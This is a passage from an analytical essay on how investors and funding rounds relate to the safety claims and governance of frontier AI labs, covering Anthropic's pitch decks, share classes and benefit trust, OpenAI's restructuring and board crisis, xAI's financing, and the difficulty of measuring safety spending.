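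Bankman-Fried, who ran the FTX exchange, led that second round. He is hard to place on either side of the argument about investors. He supported effective altruism and said he wanted to give away most of his fortune, but he also took enormous risks with other people's money and later went to prison for fraud. His investment shows that a promise of safety can attract someone willing to take such risks.

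### The 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic was showing to potential investors. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best AI at the time. It expected the training to take around 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws described earlier. It also told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

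An investor who believed this had a strong reason to want speed, because a stake in a lab would be worth a fortune if the lab was among the leaders but might be worth very little if it arrived a year late.

People have disagreed about whom Anthropic meant by "anyone". If it meant only newcomers, the company could have planned to keep pace with OpenAI without overtaking it, which would fit what some early backers thought it had promised. That's possible, but it seems strange that Anthropic wouldn't have said so when asking for a billion dollars.

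The timing partly fits the idea that the claim attracted the investors. Spark Capital, a conventional venture fund, led the round that the deck was for, and Amazon invested a few months later. But Google reportedly invested in late 2022, before the deck is known to have circulated.

Much else changed at about the same time. FTX, Anthropic's largest backer, collapsed in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and investors began looking for AI companies to back. Anthropic's next model was also going to cost more than the $704 million it had raised in its first two rounds combined. Anthropic would probably have needed new investors however it described its plans.

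Amazon's investment fits the idea less well. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first safety framework, in which it promised to hold back models above certain levels of danger until it had adequate safeguards. That same month, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Either Amazon didn't mind the promise to wait, or it didn't expect much delay.

The claim that nobody could catch the leading labs came into doubt in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that it could build a competitive model cheaply. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Lightspeed sent the first $1 billion of Anthropic's new round that same day. Lightspeed may already have been committed to paying, but it evidently didn't think a cheap competitor had ruined the investment. Leading labs can also slip, and Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic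 struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026.

### The sale of FTX's stake

FTX's bankruptcy changed Anthropic's shareholders almost by accident, which could help separate investor influence from the selection effect. The people winding up the exchange had to sell its Anthropic shares to repay customers, whatever they thought of the company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and says that institutional buyers paid a reported $884 million in 2024. That sum probably covers only part of the stake, because it would otherwise value Anthropic at about $11 billion, well below the reported $18.4 billion in that year's funding round.

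We can't learn much about investors' influence from FTX's forced sale of its Anthropic shares, because the buyers still chose to buy. The shares reportedly carried no votes, so the buyers had little direct power. The first sales also came a few weeks after the release of Claude 3 Opus, which critics regard as a broken promise, so the buyers can't have caused that release.

### What Amazon and Google bought

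Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price agreed in advance. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives that price as about $2.09 a share for the 2023 notes and $5.05 for the 2024 notes. The offering price of $83 was about 40 times the 2023 price and 16 times the 2024 price.

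Outsiders could only guess at the size of these stakes before the prospectus. In June, Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's at a mid-to-high-teens percentage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, cites the final prospectus's figures of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, all in non-voting shares. Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted the rest of its notes. Together, the two companies have invested about $51 billion, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offering price.

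Some of Anthropic's newer funding depends on its progress. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity. The public copies of the contracts leave out the exact targets. Terms like these let an investor who doubts a bold forecast withhold money unless it comes true, which makes exaggeration less useful to the lab. They also give the lab a reason to hurry, since a safety delay that reduces sales could reduce investment too.

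Broadcom finances Anthropic differently, by extending credit to it as a supplier. In March 2026, it agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on chips. Anthropic receives no cash, and the debt grows by 9% a year.

### From promises to revenue

By late 2025 Anthropic could also use its expected growth to attract investors. It had told them that revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune (2025), and Dubach gives its projection for 2026 as $26 billion. Revenue grew faster than forecast. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, for a total of $33.2 billion, so it passed the full-year projection with at least three months left in the year. The third-quarter figure equals $68 billion a year, close to the 2028 forecast two years early.

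Comparing valuation with revenue gives a rough idea of how much investors were paying for promises.

| Round | Valuation | Revenue used for comparison | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | $4.1 billion | $100 million in 2023 | 41 |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1 billion in 2024 | About 60 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Nearly $10 billion a year by December | At least 18 |
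| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion a year in the third quarter | 22 |

Investors paid much more for each dollar of sales in 2023 than in 2026, which fits the idea that claims about the future matter most in the early rounds. The revenue figures aren't strictly comparable, though, and the 2025 ratio would be higher with September's revenue instead of December's. Between the last two rows, revenue grew about sevenfold and the valuation about eightfold, so sales growth is enough to explain most of the rise in valuation.

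Dubach suggests that early investors paid extra for a lab that promised to make its rivals safer, and that this "safety premium" should shrink as Anthropic comes to resemble other frontier labs. The falling ratio is consistent with that idea, but the ratio usually falls as a young company grows, and Dubach cannot measure the premium separately.

Investors with little connection to Anthropic's first backers funded its largest rounds. The state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the February 2026 round. One backer cited "large-scale adoption among the world's most demanding organizations" in the announcement of the May round on GIC's website. The February and May rounds raised $95 billion, two-thirds of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised before it listed, while the first two rounds raised half of one percent of that total.

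Warnings about AI's dangers didn't deter these investors. In January 2026, a month before the $30 billion round, Amodei published a roughly 22,000-word essay on five kinds of risk from AI. Investors could have taken the essay, like his display of fear at the 2023 dinner, as a claim that the technology was powerful.

Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected users until it had better safeguards against hacking. In the same week in May that it announced its $65 billion round, it said it would release the model widely within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). That news would have pleased investors, but they must have negotiated such a large deal before then, and Anthropic may have announced the release because the safeguards were nearly ready.

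Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. It was raising more to cover the computing bills described earlier, most of which hadn't arrived yet. The need for cash is still a good explanation for the big rounds of 2026, but Anthropic had created that need by signing the computing contracts.

### Selling shares to the public

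Anthropic announced 980 million shares when it set the price of the offering, and its banks then used their option to buy 147 million more. Anthropic (2026) reports that it received $91.6 billion before fees, compared with the $79 billion it would have received without the option. It also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price of $83 a share, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of these companies supply computing or make the hardware for it.

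Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to 20% of the offering was for retail investors (individuals buying for themselves). That is at most about $19 billion of shares, or less than 2% of the company. All the buyers in the offering together own about 8%, much less than Amazon and Google.

Anthropic's venture investors mostly kept their shares, at least at first. Four or more venture firms stood to make at least ten times their money, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*, but existing holders supplied only about 2% of the shares in the offering.

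Buyers seem to have wanted more Anthropic stock than they could get. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, although major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Anthropic had adapted its message for these buyers. In a video for investors, Amodei said that AI could create "an age of miracles" and that the company must manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic would sound like as normal a company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic shaped its claims to suit the investors it expected. Anyone who looked only at the final claims and shareholders could easily conclude, wrongly, that the claims had determined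 who invested.

### OpenAI

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Main claim around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | $1 billion pledged, about $130 million received | None (charity) | Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other donors | AI should benefit humanity, free from the need for profit |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Undisclosed | Microsoft | It will build human-level AI and share the benefits |
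| January 2023 | $10 billion (reported) | $29 billion (reported) | Microsoft | Its AI will be increasingly safe, useful and powerful |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital | Superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | It knows how to build human-level AI |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

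OpenAI began as a charity that said it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its donors pledged $1 billion, but it received about $130 million. A charity has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could offer investors a limited profit. Contrary Research links the change to OpenAI's need to deliver returns for investors, and notes that Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year.

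The company capped returns for its first investors at 100 times what they put in, and said the cap would probably be lower for later investors. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid out $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the charity would get the other $500 million. The cap was mainly meant to share the wealth if human-level AI turned out to be enormously valuable. It was also supposed to help with safety, because investors who had reached their limit would gain nothing more if the company cut corners.

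A cap that high left investors plenty of reasons to want speed. A cap of 100 times the investment wouldn't have reduced the sixtyfold return from the successful startup in the earlier venture fund example, or Amazon's gain on its first Anthropic notes, which was about fortyfold at the offering price. It would have affected only early investors in one of the most successful companies ever.

OpenAI abandoned its cap on investor returns in its 2025 restructuring and gave investors ordinary shares. Altman said that year that a cap made sense when a single lab looked likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Investors had also pushed for the change. Under the March 2025 deal, SoftBank could cut the funding round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. This is the clearest case in these histories of investors making funding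 depend on dropping an early commitment, although Altman seems to have wanted to drop it as well.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors were giving and had just become able to offer investors a return. OpenAI had already been talking about human-level AI for years, and had published a charter about it in 2018, so the investment counts against the idea that bolder claims bring new investors.

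OpenAI's demonstrations also seem to have mattered more to Microsoft than forecasts did. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Bill Gates was the last holdout among the company's leaders. He wasn't impressed by OpenAI's robotics or its game-playing AI, and wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, researchers showed him an enlarged version of the language model GPT-2, which persuaded him enough for the deal to go ahead.

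Some of OpenAI's researchers had wondered whether training a larger model on more text would win Bill Gates over. So a potential investor's preferences may have influenced OpenAI's research before any investment was made. A study that looked for changes only after an investment would miss that influence.

OpenAI's later rounds combined bold claims with new kinds of investors. Shortly before the October 2024 round closed, Altman wrote about superintelligence arriving in a few thousand days, and two months before the SoftBank deal, he said OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI. But ChatGPT was already hugely popular, and OpenAI was planning to spend far more on data centers. The $852 billion valuation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) came after more than three years of sales to the public. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, so it will soon have to set out its claims in a prospectus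 as well.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe". It made fewer safety promises than Anthropic did when raising money.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Main claim around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion | Valor, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Kingdom Holding | AI will probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
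| December 2024 | $6 billion | About $50 billion (reported) | Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock, Qatar's state fund, Nvidia | It has built the world's largest AI supercomputer |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion (reported) | Valor, Fidelity, Qatar's state fund, Nvidia | Its next model has a 10% chance of reaching human-level AI |
| February 2026 | Merger with SpaceX | $250 billion (reported) | SpaceX shareholders | Space will soon be the cheapest place to run AI |

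Musk talked about safety early on, arguing that an AI that was curious enough would want to preserve people because they are interesting. This theory didn't commit xAI to any tests or delays. In May 2024, xAI and other labs agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. xAI produced a draft in February 2025, after it had raised $12 billion.

xAI had plenty of investors anyway. Some may have been betting on Musk, whose earlier companies had made their shareholders rich, just as investors in Safe Superintelligence were partly betting on Ilya Sutskever. Musk also made bolder predictions than most founders, so xAI can't show whether the missing safety promises helped it raise money, hurt it or made no difference.

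xAI's merger with SpaceX made its finances harder to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that SpaceX's valuation rose from $800 billion in 2025 to $1.25 trillion after the deal. Most of SpaceX's business was rockets and satellites, so its shareholders hadn't necessarily chosen to back an AI lab. SpaceX has since gone public, so many people now own a small part of xAI without having heard Musk's original pitch for it.

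### Did the investors follow the claims?

Anthropic in 2023 is the best example of a bold claim followed by a new type of investor, because its leaked pitch deck shows what it told investors in private. OpenAI in 2019 is the best counterexample, since Microsoft invested without any obvious change in OpenAI's claims. Both labs needed more money than their early backers could provide. That seems to me the simplest explanation for why funding moved from donors and wealthy individuals to venture funds, then to cloud companies, state funds and the public, although the claims probably helped each lab get a better price.

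The labs also share many investors. Sequoia and Nvidia have each backed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, four labs that have made very different promises about safety. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors chose labs whose safety promises matched their own tolerance for risk, we would expect much less overlap. Some may have chosen this way in the earliest rounds, when Tallinn and Moskovitz backed Anthropic, but the practice had largely disappeared by the time labs were raising tens of billions of dollars.

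Like the pension fund in the race model, an investor with stakes in several labs has less reason to care which one wins. But it doesn't necessarily want the whole industry to slow down. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when every lab is in a hurry.

Three labs are too few to settle whether labs tend to make bolder claims just before their investors change. If a lab's claims get bolder in half of all years, regardless of any coming change in investors, and three labs each have one important change, bolder claims will come just before all three by luck one time in eight. With five labs, the chance falls to one in 32. Both figures assume the labs are independent, but ChatGPT's success made investors everywhere more interested in AI at the same time.

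The evidence is also lopsided because we know who invested but rarely who declined. If a cautious investor had read Anthropic's 2023 deck and declined because of the race it described, that would be good evidence that a lab's claims affect which investors it attracts, but the investor wouldn't appear in any table of funding rounds. We would learn more from records of who saw each pitch and declined than from another list of shareholders.

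## How much power investors have over a lab's decisions

The size of an investor's stake and the votes attached to it are both poor guides to its power over a lab. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon was one of its largest owners but had almost no votes. Three years earlier, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but couldn't vote on who sat on OpenAI's board. Yet when that board fired the chief executive, he was back within a week, partly because OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave for Microsoft.

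### How investors put pressure on a lab

Votes and board seats give investors the most legal power. Whoever holds most of the votes can usually elect most of the directors, and the directors can fire the chief executive. An investor with a tenth of the votes can't do this alone, but a board seat lets it hear about plans early and argue against them.

An investor with few votes can still insist on a contractual right to block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. Anthropic's investors had a right of this kind for a time, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026). They elected one of the company's seven directors, and under earlier versions of its charter some decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, which meant five directors on a full board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that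 Anthropic set up to protect its mission, could elect at most four, so the trust's directors couldn't approve one of these decisions by themselves if the investors' director objected. The decisions were listed in a private agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned safety.

Investors can use a veto more effectively to stop a lab from doing something than to make it hurry. An investor that can block a merger cannot directly block three more months of testing, though it could offer to approve the merger in exchange for an earlier release.

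Investors can also release money in stages. An investor that has promised $10 billion might pay $4 billion first and the other $6 billion only if the lab meets certain conditions. Conditions about revenue or computing capacity, as in Google's and Amazon's funding of Anthropic, can make a safety delay more costly even if the investor never mentions safety.

An investor can pressure a lab by threatening not to fund its next round, even though no contract mentions this threat. Its force depends on how soon the lab will run out of money and who else would fund it. A lab with $6 billion in the bank that spends $1 billion a month has six months to find another investor. An existing investor's refusal makes the search harder, because other investors assume that it knows the company well. Leccese (2025) points out in *Strategic Investment in Competitors* that such a refusal can hurt a startup's chances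 of surviving even when the investor has no power to close it. The threat has little force against Anthropic for now, because the company had well over $200 billion after its public offering.

Private persuasion gives investors the least formal power of any channel. A founder can ignore an investor's call, but may not want to if that investor also decides whether to fund the lab next year. This channel is also the hardest to study, because a founder who changes a plan after a private conversation has no reason to announce why.

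### How contracts divide value and power

Selection effects also make it hard to measure what a contract term does, because promising startups can demand better terms. In *Venture Capital Contracts*, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg dealt with this by modeling how founders and investors search for each other and decide whether to make a deal, then fitting the model to data on startups' first funding rounds.

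Researchers found that one division of the shares gives a startup its best chance of success. Economists usually explain this by saying that a founder with too small a stake loses interest in working hard, while an investor with too small a stake has little reason to help. But investors use their bargaining power to get terms that favor them more than the terms that would make the company most valuable.

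A startup might be worth $100 million if its investor owned 20% of it, but only $90 million if the investor owned 30%. The larger stake would still raise the value of the investor's share from $20 million to $27 million, while the founder's would fall from $80 million to $63 million. The founder might still accept, because the alternative could be no funding. Leccese cites earlier research showing that the median venture-backed founder had received only one offer.

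According to Ewens and colleagues, founders still gained from having better investors, because the investors' help was worth more than what founders gave up in the terms. In their model, making it easier for founders and investors to find each other shifts bargaining power towards investors. Ebrahimian and Zhang, however, found that founders gain when there are more investors, as described earlier. Both findings can be right, because faster searching helps both sides look for alternatives, while extra investors mainly give founders more choice.

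A popular frontier lab has far more investors to choose from than a typical startup, so Ewens and colleagues' results probably overstate what an ordinary venture fund can demand from it. The lab has less choice when it wants tens of billions of dollars at once, because few organizations can invest that much, and those that can are in a good position to attach conditions.

### OpenAI's board crisis

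In November 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI's business. The charity had no shareholders, so investors in the business couldn't vote out the charity's directors. On November 17 the directors used their legal authority to fire CEO Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). Investors also put the board under heavy pressure. Four days after firing Altman, OpenAI announced his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

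Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave OpenAI believable because it had the money and computing capacity to employ almost the entire lab. Its rights as an investor had little to do with this. If the employees had gone, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no staff. Many employees also held a financial stake in OpenAI, so a collapse could have cost them a lot of money. We can't tell how many of them acted out of loyalty to Altman, how many were protecting that stake, or whether the revolt would have succeeded without the investors' pressure.

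It is also unclear how much the dispute had to do with safety. Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted partly on safety concerns, but an independent review found that it acted because of a breakdown in trust. The case therefore shows that employees and investors without votes could reverse a decision about who ran the lab. A board that delayed one model by three months would give its staff much less reason to revolt.

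The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, whose paper Gioino describes, think the directors made things worse by their own standards. The directors had decided that Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe lab, and he ended up with fewer people around him who shared that worry. Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop the brand's Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. After boycotts, lawsuits and a large fall in its market value, Unilever overruled the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In both cases the board had the formal power to act, but the people who could withdraw money or labor had more power in the end.

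### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

SoftBank had the right to shrink its 2025 funding round if OpenAI didn't restructure in time, which is the clearest documented link between later funding and OpenAI's structure. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, two months before the deadline.

State officials attached conditions too. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI confirmed that the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, could appoint and remove every director of the business. Stokel-Walker notes that the agreement also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Investors got the cap on their returns removed, but neither SoftBank's condition nor the state's required OpenAI to do less testing.

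The foundation may find it hard to use its powers. It owns 26% of the business, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which slightly reduces the conflict of interest. But under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee would have to step in to stop a release.

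Fried expects the next test to come when OpenAI tries to list its shares. He told Gioino that if investors won't pay a reasonable price because of the foundation's powers, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Low bids would then work like the threat not to fund the next round, even if no individual investor made it.

### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic designed its structure after watching what happened at other companies and changed it again before selling shares to the public. Its prospectus describes five classes of stock.

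| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
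| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes include electing the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders can vote but can't outvote the founders. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together come to roughly a tenth of the company. These shares give them votes beyond the 50.1%.

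Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct their special vote, because they decide by majority how to cast it. If they can't reach a majority, the vote follows the Class A shareholders. A tie is impossible when all seven vote yes or no, but an abstention or a departure could produce one, and public shareholders would then decide the matter.

Existing investors helped create this arrangement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* cited sources who said the company was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. An earlier story, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, said the aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The investors also gave up the board seat they alone had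 elected, since the founders now control the vote for the three directors the trust does not choose.

Investors may not have felt they were sacrificing much by giving up this power. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, and Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter suggesting that investors in technology companies with this structure have done well. Since 1980, these companies' shares have beaten comparable ones by about 19 percentage points over the first three years, while shares of technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves returns, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control, which is another selection effect.

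Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because its directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. The offering sold above its initial price range, so demand from other buyers offset any such discount.

### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026, its four trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to align the company's governance with its mission, with a say over the board that grows over time.

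Critics doubted from early on that the trust could defy investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Fried and Reiter also said that a large majority of investors could end the trust, but they thought this was a good idea. They argued that trustees who know investors can remove them will push for safety without going too far, and so won't provoke the kind of fight that OpenAI had. The drawback is that the trust could then do only what most investors would tolerate.

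Shortly before the offering, Loops found no such power in the company's charter. The charter allowed the trust's special shares to become ordinary ones only if the trust agreed. Any way to dissolve the trust against its will must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which wasn't public at the time.

The trust also weakened itself, without any action by investors, by leaving a board seat empty. A director resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't filled the seat by early October. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust, two founders and one director chosen by investors. The trust's directors couldn't outvote the other three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have broken a tie.

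Since the public offering, Anthropic's founders and employees have been the people best placed to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders do so together with the employees, whose Class E shares vote only on certain matters. The founders' 50.1% isn't enough by itself. Outside investors have less power, since they can't win a general vote without the founders. How well this protects the trust depends largely on how many employees have to agree.

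The OpenAI crisis suggests that employees might readily agree. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with a popular chief executive against a board that was supposed to protect the mission. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but many also have a lot of money in the company's shares. An employee vote could therefore bring back some of the financial pressure that the structure is meant to keep out.

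The founders' special vote will end once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Founders lose their place in the group if they quit, die or sell too many shares. After the vote ends, the trust will still elect most of the board. The board will also split at that point into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. An outsider who bought up the voting shares could then challenge only about a third of the directors each year.

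### Who can stop the founders

This structure protects the founders equally from investors who want speed and investors who want caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues hoped that pension funds and asset managers would vote for restraint at the labs. At Anthropic, those investors could win over every other Class A shareholder and still lose the vote unless the founders agreed with them. Anthropic tells Class A holders in its prospectus that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

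The trust is the main check that remains. It can choose directors who would replace a reckless chief executive, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust also chose both members of the board's committee on safety and risk, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Even so, it isn't clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule that the board must decide. He also called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees.

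Founders with this much control can refuse profitable business. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, reports that Anthropic chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing capacity for research and safety. In the filing, Anthropic also tells shareholders that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. But the same control also lets founders reject safety proposals for the sake of revenue.

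The share classes also do not protect Anthropic from the pressure that Amazon can exert through its contracts. Amazon has fewer votes in a general shareholder election than an individual who bought 100 shares in the public offering, but it has far more influence.

### The Pentagon dispute

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models is a useful test of private persuasion because it came before the founders had their special vote. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have forced companies that work with the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products.

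Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic, and they disagreed about its position. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with it. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's limits but thought that the country's adversaries were pursuing these capabilities with fewer constraints, and he disliked seeing the argument aired in public. Patrick Hable supported the company. Alberto Emprin, another investor, wrote in an Italian newsletter that Amodei had become "a kind of champion of ethics in the AI era".

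Larger investors acted more privately. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. He also met Amodei. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq, which led Anthropic's two funding rounds in 2025, contacted other investors to look for a solution. These actions don't show whether the investors wanted Anthropic to give way or the government to back down.

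Anthropic sued the government over the designation. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The company was still contesting the designation seven months after its biggest investors began looking for a way out, so if they had urged it to give in, they hadn't succeeded.

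That is some evidence against strong investor influence, but it isn't a hard test. No investor is known to have threatened to withhold money, and standing firm looked good for business at the time, so even an investor who cared only about profit could have favored it. A dispute that threatened half of the company's revenue would be a much harder test.

The six interviews show only that investors disagreed. Even if 80% of Anthropic's investors had supported the company, a random sample of six would have included at least one opponent about 74% of the time. Mathews also didn't pick the six at random. They were all willing to talk to a reporter, some had invested through separate vehicles instead of owning shares directly, and one had recently sold. Anthropic had around 270 smaller investors, whose combined opinion mattered less than the opinion of a few large ones.

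### When one investor owns shares in rival labs

The race model described earlier suggests that an investor with stakes in every lab has less reason to make any of them cut corners. However, Leccese's research suggests that shared investors sometimes help one company at the expense of another.

His model explains why. Suppose a fund owns stakes in two competing startups, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 70% chance. A startup that succeeds alone is worth $100 million to the fund, but if both succeed, competition cuts the value of each stake to $10 million. Keeping both is worth $57 million on average. If the fund could close the weaker startup at no cost, the other would be worth $70 million on average, so the fund would do better to close a company with an even chance of success. If competition were milder, so that each stake was worth $50 million when both succeeded,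 keeping both would be worth $85 million.

Leccese calls this change in how the fund treats its companies the influence effect. There is also a selection effect, in which a fund that has backed one startup in a field knows more about that field and may choose a better startup next time.

To separate a fund's influence from its choice of startups, Leccese used records of venture investments from 2008 to 2021 and sorted startups into about 200 narrow business areas. He compared each startup with itself over time, which removes constant differences in quality. He also used the fact that some funds tend to back rivals. A fund that once invested in two competing payroll companies is more likely to invest in two competing AI companies, but its payroll investments should have nothing to do with which AI company is better. If startups with such funds still fare differently, the funds' influence is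 a more likely explanation than their choice of startups.

This method works only if a fund's habit of backing competitors doesn't affect startups in some other way. Leccese notes that larger and more experienced funds are more likely to back competitors, and such funds may also be better at helping companies. That makes the method less convincing than one that relies on startups and investors being matched by accident.

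After a fund invested in a rival of a startup it already backed, the first startup did worse than startups that shared no investor with a competitor. The startup it backed later did better and raised at least 48% more venture money. Leccese attributes part of this advantage to selection and part to influence. Both startups benefited when the fund invested in them within the same year, which left it little time to learn from the first.

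Leccese cites a study of drug development by Li, Liu and Taylor, which found that funds with stakes in similar projects tended to withhold money from those that fell behind. An investor in several frontier labs might likewise withhold money from one that paused for safety tests, even if it didn't object to the tests. The investor could also pass information from one lab to another. Leccese mentions a lawsuit in which the security company Alarm.com accused an investor of misusing confidential information after the investor backed a competitor. Labs that fear this may tell their investors less about their models' capabilities, including dangerous ones.

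But Leccese studied startups that depended on their venture funds, and measured how much money they raised, not how carefully they behaved. A fund that owns 1% of a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't close the lab or cut off its funding. Investors also don't seem to expect one lab to take the whole market, since they have valued both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $800 billion. A shared investor therefore has good reason to keep both labs going. Cloud companies that supply several labs have more power to favor one, because they can decide which lab gets scarce computing capacity first.

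## Effects on safety spending and public disclosure

No investor is known to have told a frontier lab to cut its safety budget. If one had, outsiders would struggle to notice, because labs don't publish a full breakdown of their safety spending. Labs' public disclosures are easier to compare than their spending, though the labs choose much of what goes into them.

### Why safety budgets are mostly guesswork

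Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research. That includes $300 million for a team studying how to control future models, $800 million for training current models to refuse dangerous requests, $900 million for monitoring them, and $1 billion for protecting them from theft. The lab could honestly claim to spend either 3% or 30% of its research budget on safety. Some of this work also makes the product easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably classify it as something other than safety.

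Outsiders often estimate safety spending from proxies, such as the share of publications about safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. This share may differ from safety's share of spending, because labs keep much of their research private and one paper can cost a thousand times as much as another.

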